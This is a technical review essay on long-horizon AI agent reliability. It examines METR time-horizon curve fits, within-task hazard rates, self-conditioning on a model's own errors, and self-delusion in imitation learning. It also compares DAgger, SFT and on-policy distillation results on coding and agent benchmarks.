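METR's log-logistic curve and Hamilton's Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Ord reports a slightly better fit for the log-logistic but finds the Weibull more plausible in principle. The curves are nearly the same in the middle of the range, but at 99% reliability the Weibull gives a time horizon only one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. Much useful work needs at least that level of reliability.

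Better data would be hard to collect. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and very few of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design errors, no agent could score above 98%, and the method would put every agent's 99% horizon at zero. Even the 80% horizons that METR publishes depend partly on results from tasks of other lengths. METR fits one curve with two adjustable numbers to all of an agent's results, so improving on very hard tasks can shorten an agent's 80% horizon.

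### Longer tasks are also harder tasks

METR's curves compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, and none of them follow an agent through a single task. When an agent fails a task that takes a person eight hours, the reason may be that the task has more steps where the agent can make a mistake, or that it requires a skill the agent lacks.

METR's repeated runs suggest that missing skills explain much of the failure on longer tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so if random slips accumulated at the same rate in every task, it would have a roughly even chance on each of these. METR normally launches six runs per task, and at even odds all six would have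 the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks. The 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks that GPT-5 can do and tasks that it can't.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the hazard per minute were constant, a 30-minute task would offer 15 times as much opportunity to fail as a 2-minute one.

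Comparing similar tasks reduces this problem. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families and measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Within families, longer tasks had lower success rates. According to the paper, this association doesn't prove that length causes failure, since a longer task in the same family can still be harder at each step.

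Mixing easy and hard tasks can also produce Hamilton's result when no task has a falling hazard rate. Suppose every task has a constant hazard rate, but half are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate fitted to that figure would predict 8% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 36%, nearly all of them easy. Anyone who fitted one curve to these results would conclude that the hazard rate falls with time. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

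Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved how little the combined curve reveals. Zhao's model gives each task its own difficulty Z and assumes that the mixture of difficulties is the same at every length. The agent then succeeds on a task of length t with probability

$$\exp\!\left(-Z\,(t/s)^{k}\right)$$

where s sets the scale and k is now the shape within a single task. A combined Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 can come from tasks with any k of 0.6 or more. That includes tasks whose hazard rate falls, stays constant or rises.

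### What repeated runs add

Zhao found a way to estimate k within tasks from repeated runs. Two runs of the same task both succeed with probability $\exp(-2Z(t/s)^k)$. This equals the chance of one success on a task of the same difficulty Z that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. The equality survives averaging over tasks, so

$$P(\text{two successes at length } t)=S\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its chance of completing two one-hour tasks in a row should equal its chance of completing one two-hour task. If the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, the single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, and if the rate rises, it is shorter.

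Zhao found no clear evidence in METR's data that the hazard rate falls within tasks for any model. Runs that METR had launched at different times suggested a rising rate for all five leading models in its first data release and for three of five leading models in the later release. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models in the later release showed a clear rise. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of how often four runs all succeed. The task length at which this happens half the time was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard rate predicts that it would be four times shorter.

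These results undermine Hamilton's conclusion, but they don't establish that agents deteriorate as they work. Zhao's method assumes that an eight-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for seven more hours, and METR never observes the same task at two lengths. If a task's difficulty for an agent rises faster than the time a person needs to complete it, k comes out above 1 even when the agent's reliability doesn't change as it works. The frequent all-or-nothing results, like those of GPT-5, also raise the estimate of k. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run agents repeatedly on versions of the same task cut off at different points.

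### Why these curves don't test imitation alone

METR's results count against LeCun's conclusion. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens on a task it completes half the time. Under LeCun's formula, it would make about seven fatal errors per million tokens. Either models can be that accurate, or they repair many of their mistakes. In both cases, writing one token at a time hasn't kept them from completing long tasks.

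We can learn much less about imitation from METR's measurements, because most of the agents it measured were also trained with reinforcement learning. METR notes that developers train models extensively on tasks with automatic scoring, and that any task a program can grade, such as METR's own, can serve as a training environment. Newsroom America also credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and math. Such training gives a model practice in situations its own actions lead to, which could explain a long horizon or a slow decline in success.

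METR's data include some early models that learned only to predict text, but their time horizons are very short. METR can't tell whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds, though the difference barely changes the growth trend. A model that fails at almost everything longer than a few seconds can't show how quickly an imitation-only agent's success would fall over hours of work.

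## Models that make more mistakes after seeing their own

An agent's error rate may rise during a task because its own mistakes build up in its context. METR's data can't show whether this happens, since METR's longer tasks are also harder. Sinha and colleagues used a task in which every step is equally hard, and found that language models are more likely to make a mistake when their context already contains some. They call this effect self-conditioning.

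### A task with equally hard steps

The model first receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model is given all the knowledge and the plan it needs, so it only has to carry out the steps. In the main experiments it had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

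Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until about turn 69.

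Models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers, so neither operation alone explained the errors. Accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given directly in the prompt, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had last reported, so a wrong total at turn 10 didn't make turn 11 wrong. This score also fell as the turns went on, which means the error rate was rising.

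### Planting errors in the history

The rise in mistakes could come from the length of the input, since models often do worse with long inputs whatever they contain, or from the model seeing its own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than at turn 1 even when all the earlier answers are correct, the drop is due to length. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises is due to the errors, because the length stays the same.

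Both effects appeared, and model size affected them differently. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models still completed more turns overall, presumably because they made their first mistake later.

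This is strong evidence that the errors cause further errors, since nothing else in the context changed. Two studies from 2026 found related effects on other tasks. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into the context as if the model had already given them to the same question. Performance fell in most of their tests on ten models, and it fell by at least another 14% when they planted five wrong answers instead of one.

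In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) had models answer series of related questions without planting wrong answers in the history. On one set of factual questions, three open models gave a wrong answer 74% of the time after a wrong answer and 62% of the time after a right one. This is weaker evidence than planting wrong answers would give, because neighboring questions were on similar topics, and a model that doesn't know one answer may not know the next. The link weakened when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, but that would also happen if shared topics were the cause.

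### Why a predictor would continue its own mistakes

A language model learns to produce likely continuations of text. Text that contains errors usually comes from an error-prone writer, so its continuation is likely to contain more errors.

Suppose that careless writers, who get 30% of steps wrong, wrote a tenth of the worked sums in the training data, and careful writers, who get 1% wrong, wrote the rest. A perfect predictor then gives a 3.9% chance of an error at the first step. After one wrong step, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 10% to 77%, and the predicted chance of an error at the next step rises to 23%. This inference is correct for text that other people wrote, but the model also applies it to its own errors, and so starts to imitate a careless writer even though no such writer produced the text.

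In this example, errors cluster but don't become more common over time. A perfect predictor that writes by sampling reproduces the statistics of its training data, in which 3.9% of steps are wrong at both turn 1 and turn 100. The decline that Sinha and colleagues measured therefore requires another source of errors. Most likely, the models can't reliably keep a running total without writing out their work. Each mistake then makes the history look more like a careless writer's.

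Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same tendency that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. This would explain why it also occurs in larger models, since they are better at picking up patterns from their context.

Text generation researchers have long known of a related problem called exposure bias. During training, a model predicts each word from correct earlier text, but in use it continues its own text. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2015 papers on this mismatch and compares it to the covariate shift that Ross and colleagues studied. One of those papers, by Ranzato and colleagues, proposed using reinforcement learning so that models would learn to correct their earlier mistakes. Exposure bias arises because the model's own text differs from its training data, but self-conditioning can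 arise even when the two are similar, because the training data also contain runs of errors.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

The problem gets worse when the demonstrator knows something the learner can't observe. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of this learns that people open each box half the time and always find the prize. When the model acts alone, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

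An unsuccessful result doesn't always correct the mistake. In another of their examples, there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator has a good idea which machine is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The learner starts with no idea, so each machine has a 20% chance of being the best. Say it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that machine θ is the best, given the action a and the outcome o, is

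$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The middle factor, P(a | θ), treats the choice of machine as evidence of what the chooser knew. This is right when the demonstrator chose, but the factor should be left out when the learner chose, because the learner's choice carries no information about θ.

| | Own choice counted as a clue | Own choice left out |
|---|---|---|
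| Weight for machine 3 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| Weight for each other machine | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Probability that machine 3 is best | 33% | 8% |
| Chance of choosing machine 3 next | 27% | 14% |

An agent that treats its own choices as evidence of which machine is best becomes more likely to repeat an action that has just failed. Each further failure on machine 3 doubles the agent's odds that machine 3 is the best. In one simulated run by Ortega and colleagues, machine 1 was the best, but such an agent chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. In three runs where the agent didn't treat its own choices as evidence, it had mostly settled on machine 1 by the end.

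More data and a larger model don't help here, because the model already predicts the demonstrator's actions perfectly. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, since it assumes that the demonstrator acts only on information the learner also has.

Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act during training while the demonstrator, who knows the hidden fact, names the action they would have taken. The procedure resembles DAgger, except that the learner needs the demonstrator's answers no matter how well it predicts, while DAgger's benefit over cloning shrinks as the learner's predictions improve.

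They describe learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem. Once the learner picks a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. A second recording that starts with the learner's action can't replace it, because the prize may have been in a different place.

How much this matters for a coding agent depends on how quickly the computer's replies reveal what the demonstrator knew. A programmer who knows a codebase may open the right file immediately. If a model trained to imitate that programmer opens the wrong file, the contents will often make the mistake obvious, and the model will then give little weight to having chosen that file. The risk is greater when the contents are ambiguous. Discarding failed demonstrations may also increase the risk. If a demonstrator guesses between two fixes and the developer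 keeps only the runs in which the guess was right, the model will see only correct guesses.

### Agents that repeat failed actions

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that small language models tend to repeat actions that have just failed. The study compared the probabilities from six models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, before and after adding a failed tool call and its error message to the history. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

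These models seem to have been mainly copying the failed call from their context, which is a simpler cause than a false inference about a demonstrator's knowledge. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, most of the increase remained. The text of the call accounted for 83% of the increase, and replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt altogether made exact repetition more common, because a model that always picks its most likely action will make the same choice again in the same context.

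Copying was weaker in the larger of these models, so the figures probably overstate the problem for current agents. Copying can't fully explain the running-sum results, because the right answer changes at every turn and repeating an old total would usually produce a different kind of error from the planted ones.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using failed agent runs that another team had annotated. They judged that something like it was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. These estimates are rough because they looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, which an agent may also do if it lacks the skill to do anything else.

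A mistake in the context can be useful if the agent has repaired it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within agent runs and found that, after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. The earlier repair may have served as an example, though part of the difference is probably because some types of error are easier to fix than others.

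### What reasoning before answering changes

Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error test with Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter what share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Or earlier turns may influence the models less because the software deletes the reasoning from those turns, so the models reason afresh each time. The researchers read some of the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

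Other tests by Sinha and colleagues also suggest that the history contributes to the errors. Models that didn't reason did better when they saw only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns they saw, the more they improved. Asking models to check their earlier total before each answer helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled up their context and accuracy later collapsed. The checks hardly changed the results of the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

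Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step didn't remove self-conditioning. But these models stopped reasoning unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the context, so Sinha and colleagues left it there and planted errors in it. The Gemma and Qwen3 tests therefore differed both in how the models had learned to reason and in what their contexts contained.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed with more than six words. With it, the limits for leading models of 2025 were:

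| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These results don't test resistance to planted errors, because the context contains no earlier answers. Models that are good at long calculations may not always be good at recovering from errors. Schweim and Ahmad (2026) tested ten models in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* and found that the length of task chain a model could complete was only partly correlated with how well it recovered from errors, although GPT-5 was best at both.

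Ignoring earlier answers works in the running-sum task because all the words are still in the context, so the model can add them up again. An agent that has changed a file or a database can't start again so easily, because the change is still there.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over from other agents at 319 points where those agents had entered a wrong value in a planning task. When they rewrote the history to show the right value but left the wrong one in the plan, the share of upcoming entries that the models got right fell from 50% to 44%. A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of equal length with no useful content. Removing errors from an agent's context can therefore do harm if their effects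 remain.

### Whether the cure needs reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning were the only way to prevent self-conditioning, agents trained only by imitation would be at a lasting disadvantage on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues describe the Qwen3 reasoning models as trained with reinforcement learning, but that description is misleading for the smaller ones. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models with up to 14 billion parameters learned from larger Qwen3 models in two stages. They were first trained on the larger models' answers. Then they generated their own answers and were trained to match the probabilities a larger model gave each token. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) also attributes the smaller models' reasoning mode to these two stages.

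Neither stage rewards correct answers. The running-sum experiments used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. If the reasoning test included any of the three smaller ones, a model can avoid self-conditioning on this task without learning to reason from reward. But the second stage gave the smaller models practice on their own outputs, so the result doesn't show that copying fixed demonstrations is enough to avoid self-conditioning.

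Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, came closer to testing models that learned to reason from demonstrations. They gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two wrong solutions, mostly by other models, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four numbers to make 24. On a harder subset of these puzzles, accuracy fell sharply:

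| Model | No earlier attempt shown | One wrong attempt shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 80% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 33% |
| Qwen-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 16% |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 5% |

The two distilled models learned to reason by copying the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained by reinforcement learning. They lost the largest share of their accuracy, but they also started out the weakest, so their training method may not be the reason. Nemotron-32B lost the least. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on another model's reasoning may have made the Nemotron models more robust, which would mean that imitation can help.

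The Qwen3 results also show that reasoning doesn't always protect models from earlier mistakes. Wrong totals from earlier turns hardly affected Qwen3 reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' test, but seeing a wrong attempt at the puzzle it was solving lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by nearly half. The prompt told models to examine the wrong attempt, whereas they could ignore the old totals. Their new solutions resembled the attempt in structure, even when they were told it was wrong. The strongest models lost much less accuracy. On a set of difficult competition problems, one wrong attempt lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 88% to 82%.

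Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Nam and colleagues used it to train small models on questions with checkable answers, but the models were still vulnerable to wrong answers in their context. Models trained with wrong answers in their contexts did 43% to 60% better when they saw wrong answers than models with ordinary training. Practice at answering correctly after a mistake seems to matter more than reward alone.

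Demonstrations could in principle provide that practice, but the early results are mixed. Cheng and colleagues partly restored GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by fine-tuning it on examples of starting over after a wrong attempt. But *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) found that supervised training on artificial errors did little. A more direct test would repeat the running-sum experiment on two copies of one base model, one trained to reason using only fixed demonstrations and the other also trained with reinforcement learning.

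## Teacher demonstrations compared with training on the agent's own states

Researchers can estimate how much covariate shift lowers a language-model agent's performance by training two copies of the same model. One copy learns only from situations its teacher reached, and the other also learns from situations it reached itself. If the rest of the training is the same, any difference in how many tasks they solve is due to relying on demonstrations alone. In bug-fixing tests from 2025 and 2026, the best methods that trained agents on situations they had reached themselves scored about four to seven percentage points higher than training on demonstrations alone, though the rest of the training was rarely identical.

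Most of these tests used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks based on real problem reports from software projects.

### Three ways to use the student's own states

Li and colleagues adapted DAgger to train Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a Qwen3 teacher with 30 billion. At each turn, either the teacher or the student acts, chosen at random. As in the original DAgger, the student trains to predict what the teacher would have done at every turn, regardless of which one acted.

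Training ran for five rounds of 512 tasks. The teacher took every turn in the first round, about 80% of turns in the second and about 60% in the rest. At the 60% rate, a student that has just taken a turn has less than a 3% chance of also taking the next four. The data therefore contain many brief detours by the student but few long ones. In a second version of the method, the student acts alone for up to 40 turns, and then the teacher finishes the task.

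Lauffer and colleagues also let the student start and the teacher finish, switching at a random turn up to turn 30. The teacher sees the student's history but isn't told that another model produced it. The researchers discard runs whose final code fails the tests, and they train the student only on the teacher's turns. In one of these runs, the student spent 29 turns rereading the same few files without finding the bug. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then took over and found and fixed it. Lauffer explains that a single switch takes less computation than asking the teacher at every turn, because the teacher has to process the student's history from scratch only once. It also produces a finished run that the tests can grade.

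He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-OPD*, used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher never acts. The student attempts the whole task, and each token $y_i$ that it writes gets the score

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_i \mid \text{history})-\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_i \mid \text{history})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is about 0.7 and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the score is about −0.7 and training makes the token less likely. Another version compares the two models' probabilities for the student's 128 most likely tokens at each position.

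A rule that allowed imitation but forbade reinforcement learning would raise different questions about these methods. In the methods of Li and Lauffer, the student still learns by predicting a teacher's actions, although collecting the data requires running the student on tasks. By contrast, *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) proved that on-policy distillation amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward for every token, which comes from the teacher rather than from the outcome of the task.

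### Gains over demonstrations alone

Li and colleagues tested their students on 466 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, because the other 34 wouldn't run on their system.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on teacher demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
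| DAgger variant | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger variant beat SFT by 4.4 points with the smaller student and 6.4 with the larger one, or about 20 and 30 tasks. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the 95% intervals run from roughly −1 to 10 points and from 1 to 12. The true intervals are probably narrower, because both agents attempted the same tasks. Reinforcement learning helped little here, but it used only 293 training tasks, and students this weak rarely succeed, so they get little reward to learn from.

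The two kinds of training also differed in ways unrelated to covariate shift, including their learning rates and the amount of data. The SFT students learned only from the teacher's 684 successful runs. The DAgger students learned from up to 2,560 runs, and the researchers removed only those that didn't end with a valid code change. In a comparison with equal numbers of training samples, the 4B DAgger student eventually solved 26 of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the SFT student peaked at 20 and then fell to 19. The extra data therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although a final difference of seven tasks out of 100 is small.

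Lauffer and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using a 32B student that had already learned from 2,000 demonstrations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on 3,000 more demonstrations raised this to 36.0%, while training on 2,000 more demonstrations and 961 runs in which Claude took over from the student raised it to 40.0%. Both versions had the same teacher, loss and filters, and almost the same number of runs, so the 4.0-point gap is the best available estimate of what the student's own states add. With smaller datasets, the gap was 4.6 points. The relative gain was about the same for a 7B student (14%) as for the 32B student (13%), so there is no sign that the penalty for training only on demonstrations shrinks between these sizes.

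The benefit came from the teacher's responses to the student's states, not from the student's own actions. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the 32B student on its own turns in the mixed runs, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, close to its starting score. Fine-tuning it only on its own successful runs made it much worse.

Small choices in preparing the data mattered about as much as which states the agent was trained on. Some runs passed the tests even though the agent repeated an action many times or read files excessively. Leaving 45 such runs in the training data lowered the 32B student's score to 36.4%, which would have eliminated nearly all of its advantage over training on demonstrations. Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. An earlier team reported 40.2% for its own 32B model, but the same model scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

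### How far a student departs from its teacher

In the theory, what matters is how often the student disagrees with its teacher in the situations the student reaches. Li and colleagues measured something close to this. They had the 4B student attempt 100 tasks and compared its probabilities with the teacher's at every token, using the reverse KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}})=\sum_a \pi_{\text{student}}(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a)}$$

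The divergence is 0 when the two models agree completely. A value of 0.10 means the student gives the tokens it writes about 11% more probability than the teacher would, as a geometric average. The divergence is better evidence of a mismatch than the growing distance between histories that Lauffer and colleagues found, because it compares the two models' choices in the same situation.

Under SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under both methods that mixed student and teacher turns, it stayed near 0.10 after the initial fall. Demonstrations alone therefore removed most of the student's disagreement with its teacher, even in states the student had reached by itself. The later rise undid only about 15% of that improvement.

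Li and colleagues attribute the rise to covariate shift, but overfitting could also cause it. A student that trains on the same demonstrations many times may start to memorize them and diverge from the teacher everywhere, including in situations the teacher would reach. The researchers report the divergence only for the student's runs. To tell the two causes apart, they would also have to measure it on new runs by the teacher. If it rose only on the student's runs, covariate shift would be the better explanation.

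Error on the teacher's states can also be a poor guide to how well an agent will perform. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares ways to allocate a limited amount of teacher help, including on HotpotQA, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching Wikipedia. In 10 of 11 SFT runs, the loss on unseen demonstrations was lowest after one pass through the data, but the agent's accuracy on the questions kept rising for several more passes. Choosing the version with the lowest loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. Stopping training of the SFT baseline too early could therefore create a gap as large as the ones that other teams attribute to covariate shift.

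### What each kind of training taught

Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 assign one main cause to each failed attempt. As shares of all 466 tasks, the approximate results for the 4B student were:

| Outcome | Starting model | SFT | DAgger variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 11% | 23% | 27% |
| Submitted a wrong solution | 30% | 42% | 45% |
| Changed the wrong file | 9% | 18% | 14% |
| Syntax or runtime error | 3% | 15% | 11% |
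| Submitted nothing | 48% | 2% | 2% |

The starting model submitted nothing on nearly half the tasks, and SFT almost eliminated this failure. The share of submitted changes that were correct rose only from 21% to 23% with SFT, and reached 28% with the DAgger variant. SFT seems mainly to have taught the student to finish tasks. It may also have improved the student's fixes more than these percentages show, because the starting model probably submitted changes mostly on the easier tasks.

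Compared with SFT, the DAgger variant reduced both wrong-file changes and syntax or runtime errors by about four percentage points. This fits the theory quite well, since both errors lead to situations that a competent teacher rarely reaches. Some of the attempts saved from these errors still ended in a wrong solution, and wrong solutions became slightly more common. A single model labeled the errors, and Li and colleagues don't report how well its labels match a person's.

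Lauffer and colleagues ran a similar analysis with GPT-5 as the judge and found less evidence of better recovery. Before further training, their 32B student got stuck in a loop and submitted nothing on about 12% of tasks. This fell to 9% with more demonstrations and to 10% with the mixture that included teacher takeovers. Takeovers improved the overall score but didn't help the student get out of loops any more than ordinary demonstrations did.

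SFT still provided most of the improvement in Li and colleagues' experiments, accounting for 11.7 of the 16.1 points between the starting 4B model and its DAgger version, and for 15.7 of the 22.1 points with the 8B model. It doubled one student's score and tripled the other's on tasks that can take dozens of turns. Gains this large would be hard to explain if small departures from the teacher usually ruined a run. Covariate shift measurably lowered the students' scores, but by much less than the demonstrations raised them.

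### When copying a teacher makes a student worse

SFT had the opposite effect on a stronger student. He et al. used Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher and Qwen3.5-9B as the student. The student's developer had already trained it to follow instructions, and it already solved more than half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. He et al. used 5,000 training tasks and averaged each score over four test runs. They also tested the student on two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual one.

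| Training | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.9% | 35.9% | 43.0% |
| SFT on the teacher's runs | 54.8% | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| Teacher scores each token the student wrote | 61.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% |
| Teacher scores the student's 128 likeliest tokens | 60.5% | 39.4% | 45.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between SFT and the better scoring method was 6.9 points. This probably overstates the effect of covariate shift, because He and colleagues didn't remove failed runs from either kind of training. They acknowledge that SFT on only the teacher's successful runs would be a stronger baseline and would probably recover part of the gap, but they left that test for later. Keeping failed runs probably hurts SFT more, because a student that trains on a failed teacher run learns to copy the actions that led to the failure, whereas in a failed student run the teacher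 can still mark down the student's bad choices.

SFT may also have harmed the student by overwriting behavior that already worked. He and colleagues suggest that copying the teacher's runs distorted the student's existing behavior. *PG-SFT* (2026) describes a way this could happen. Some of a teacher's wording is peculiar to the teacher and remains unlikely under the student's model even given the action the teacher chose. Training the student to reproduce that wording changes its behavior without improving its decisions, so *PG-SFT* gives such turns less weight. This damage would occur even if the student never left the situations in its demonstrations. It should also matter more for a student that starts out strong, which may be why SFT helped Li's weak students and hurt this one.

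The two methods also used different loss functions. Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of the loss from the effect of the states. They trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters to solve math problems, using every combination of two text sources (the teacher or the student) and two losses. One loss was a version of the usual SFT loss that uses all the teacher's probabilities, and the other was reverse KL divergence, which on-policy distillation normally uses. Training on the student's own text raised average accuracy by 1.8 points, while switching to reverse KL raised it by 2.45. If these results carried over to coding agents, the loss could account for a large part of the gap He and colleagues found.

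The ranking of the methods also varies across tasks. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compared on-policy distillation with SFT on short teacher continuations, in which the teacher takes over from the student for at most three turns. Both methods use the student's states. On ALFWorld's household tasks, a small student started at a 71.5% success rate in unfamiliar rooms. The short continuations raised it to 77.2%, while on-policy distillation raised it to at most 72.9%, even with almost 15 times as much computing time.

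Reverse KL can also fail badly. He and colleagues used the 128-token version to train GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, and the model began to repeat itself severely while its training loss fell. Scoring only the tokens the student had written was stable and raised the model's score by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 3.4 on the multilingual test.

He and colleagues also tried collecting the student's runs only once, before training, and having the teacher score them in advance, whereas DAgger collects new runs in every round. With the 9B student, the one-time version did about as well as fresh runs and used less than half the computing time. When the teacher scored the tokens the student had written, the one-time version reached 63.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 36.5% on Pro, compared with 61.3% and 38.7% for fresh runs. A student that is already competent may not change enough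 during a short training run for its old runs to become outdated.

### Whether the gap grows with task length

The theory predicts that a cloned agent falls further behind as tasks get longer. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* covers tasks of different lengths, and compares teacher continuations from the student's states with the best result from full demonstrations:

| Task | Turn limit in training runs | Gain over demonstrations | 95% interval |
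|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (search questions) | 5 | 0.5 points | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev (command line) | 32 | 5.4 points | 0.4 to 10.4 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 50 | 1.1 points | −1.5 to 3.8 |

The gain was smallest on the shortest tasks, but it didn't increase steadily with length. The tasks also differed in subject, student, teacher and amount of data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length.

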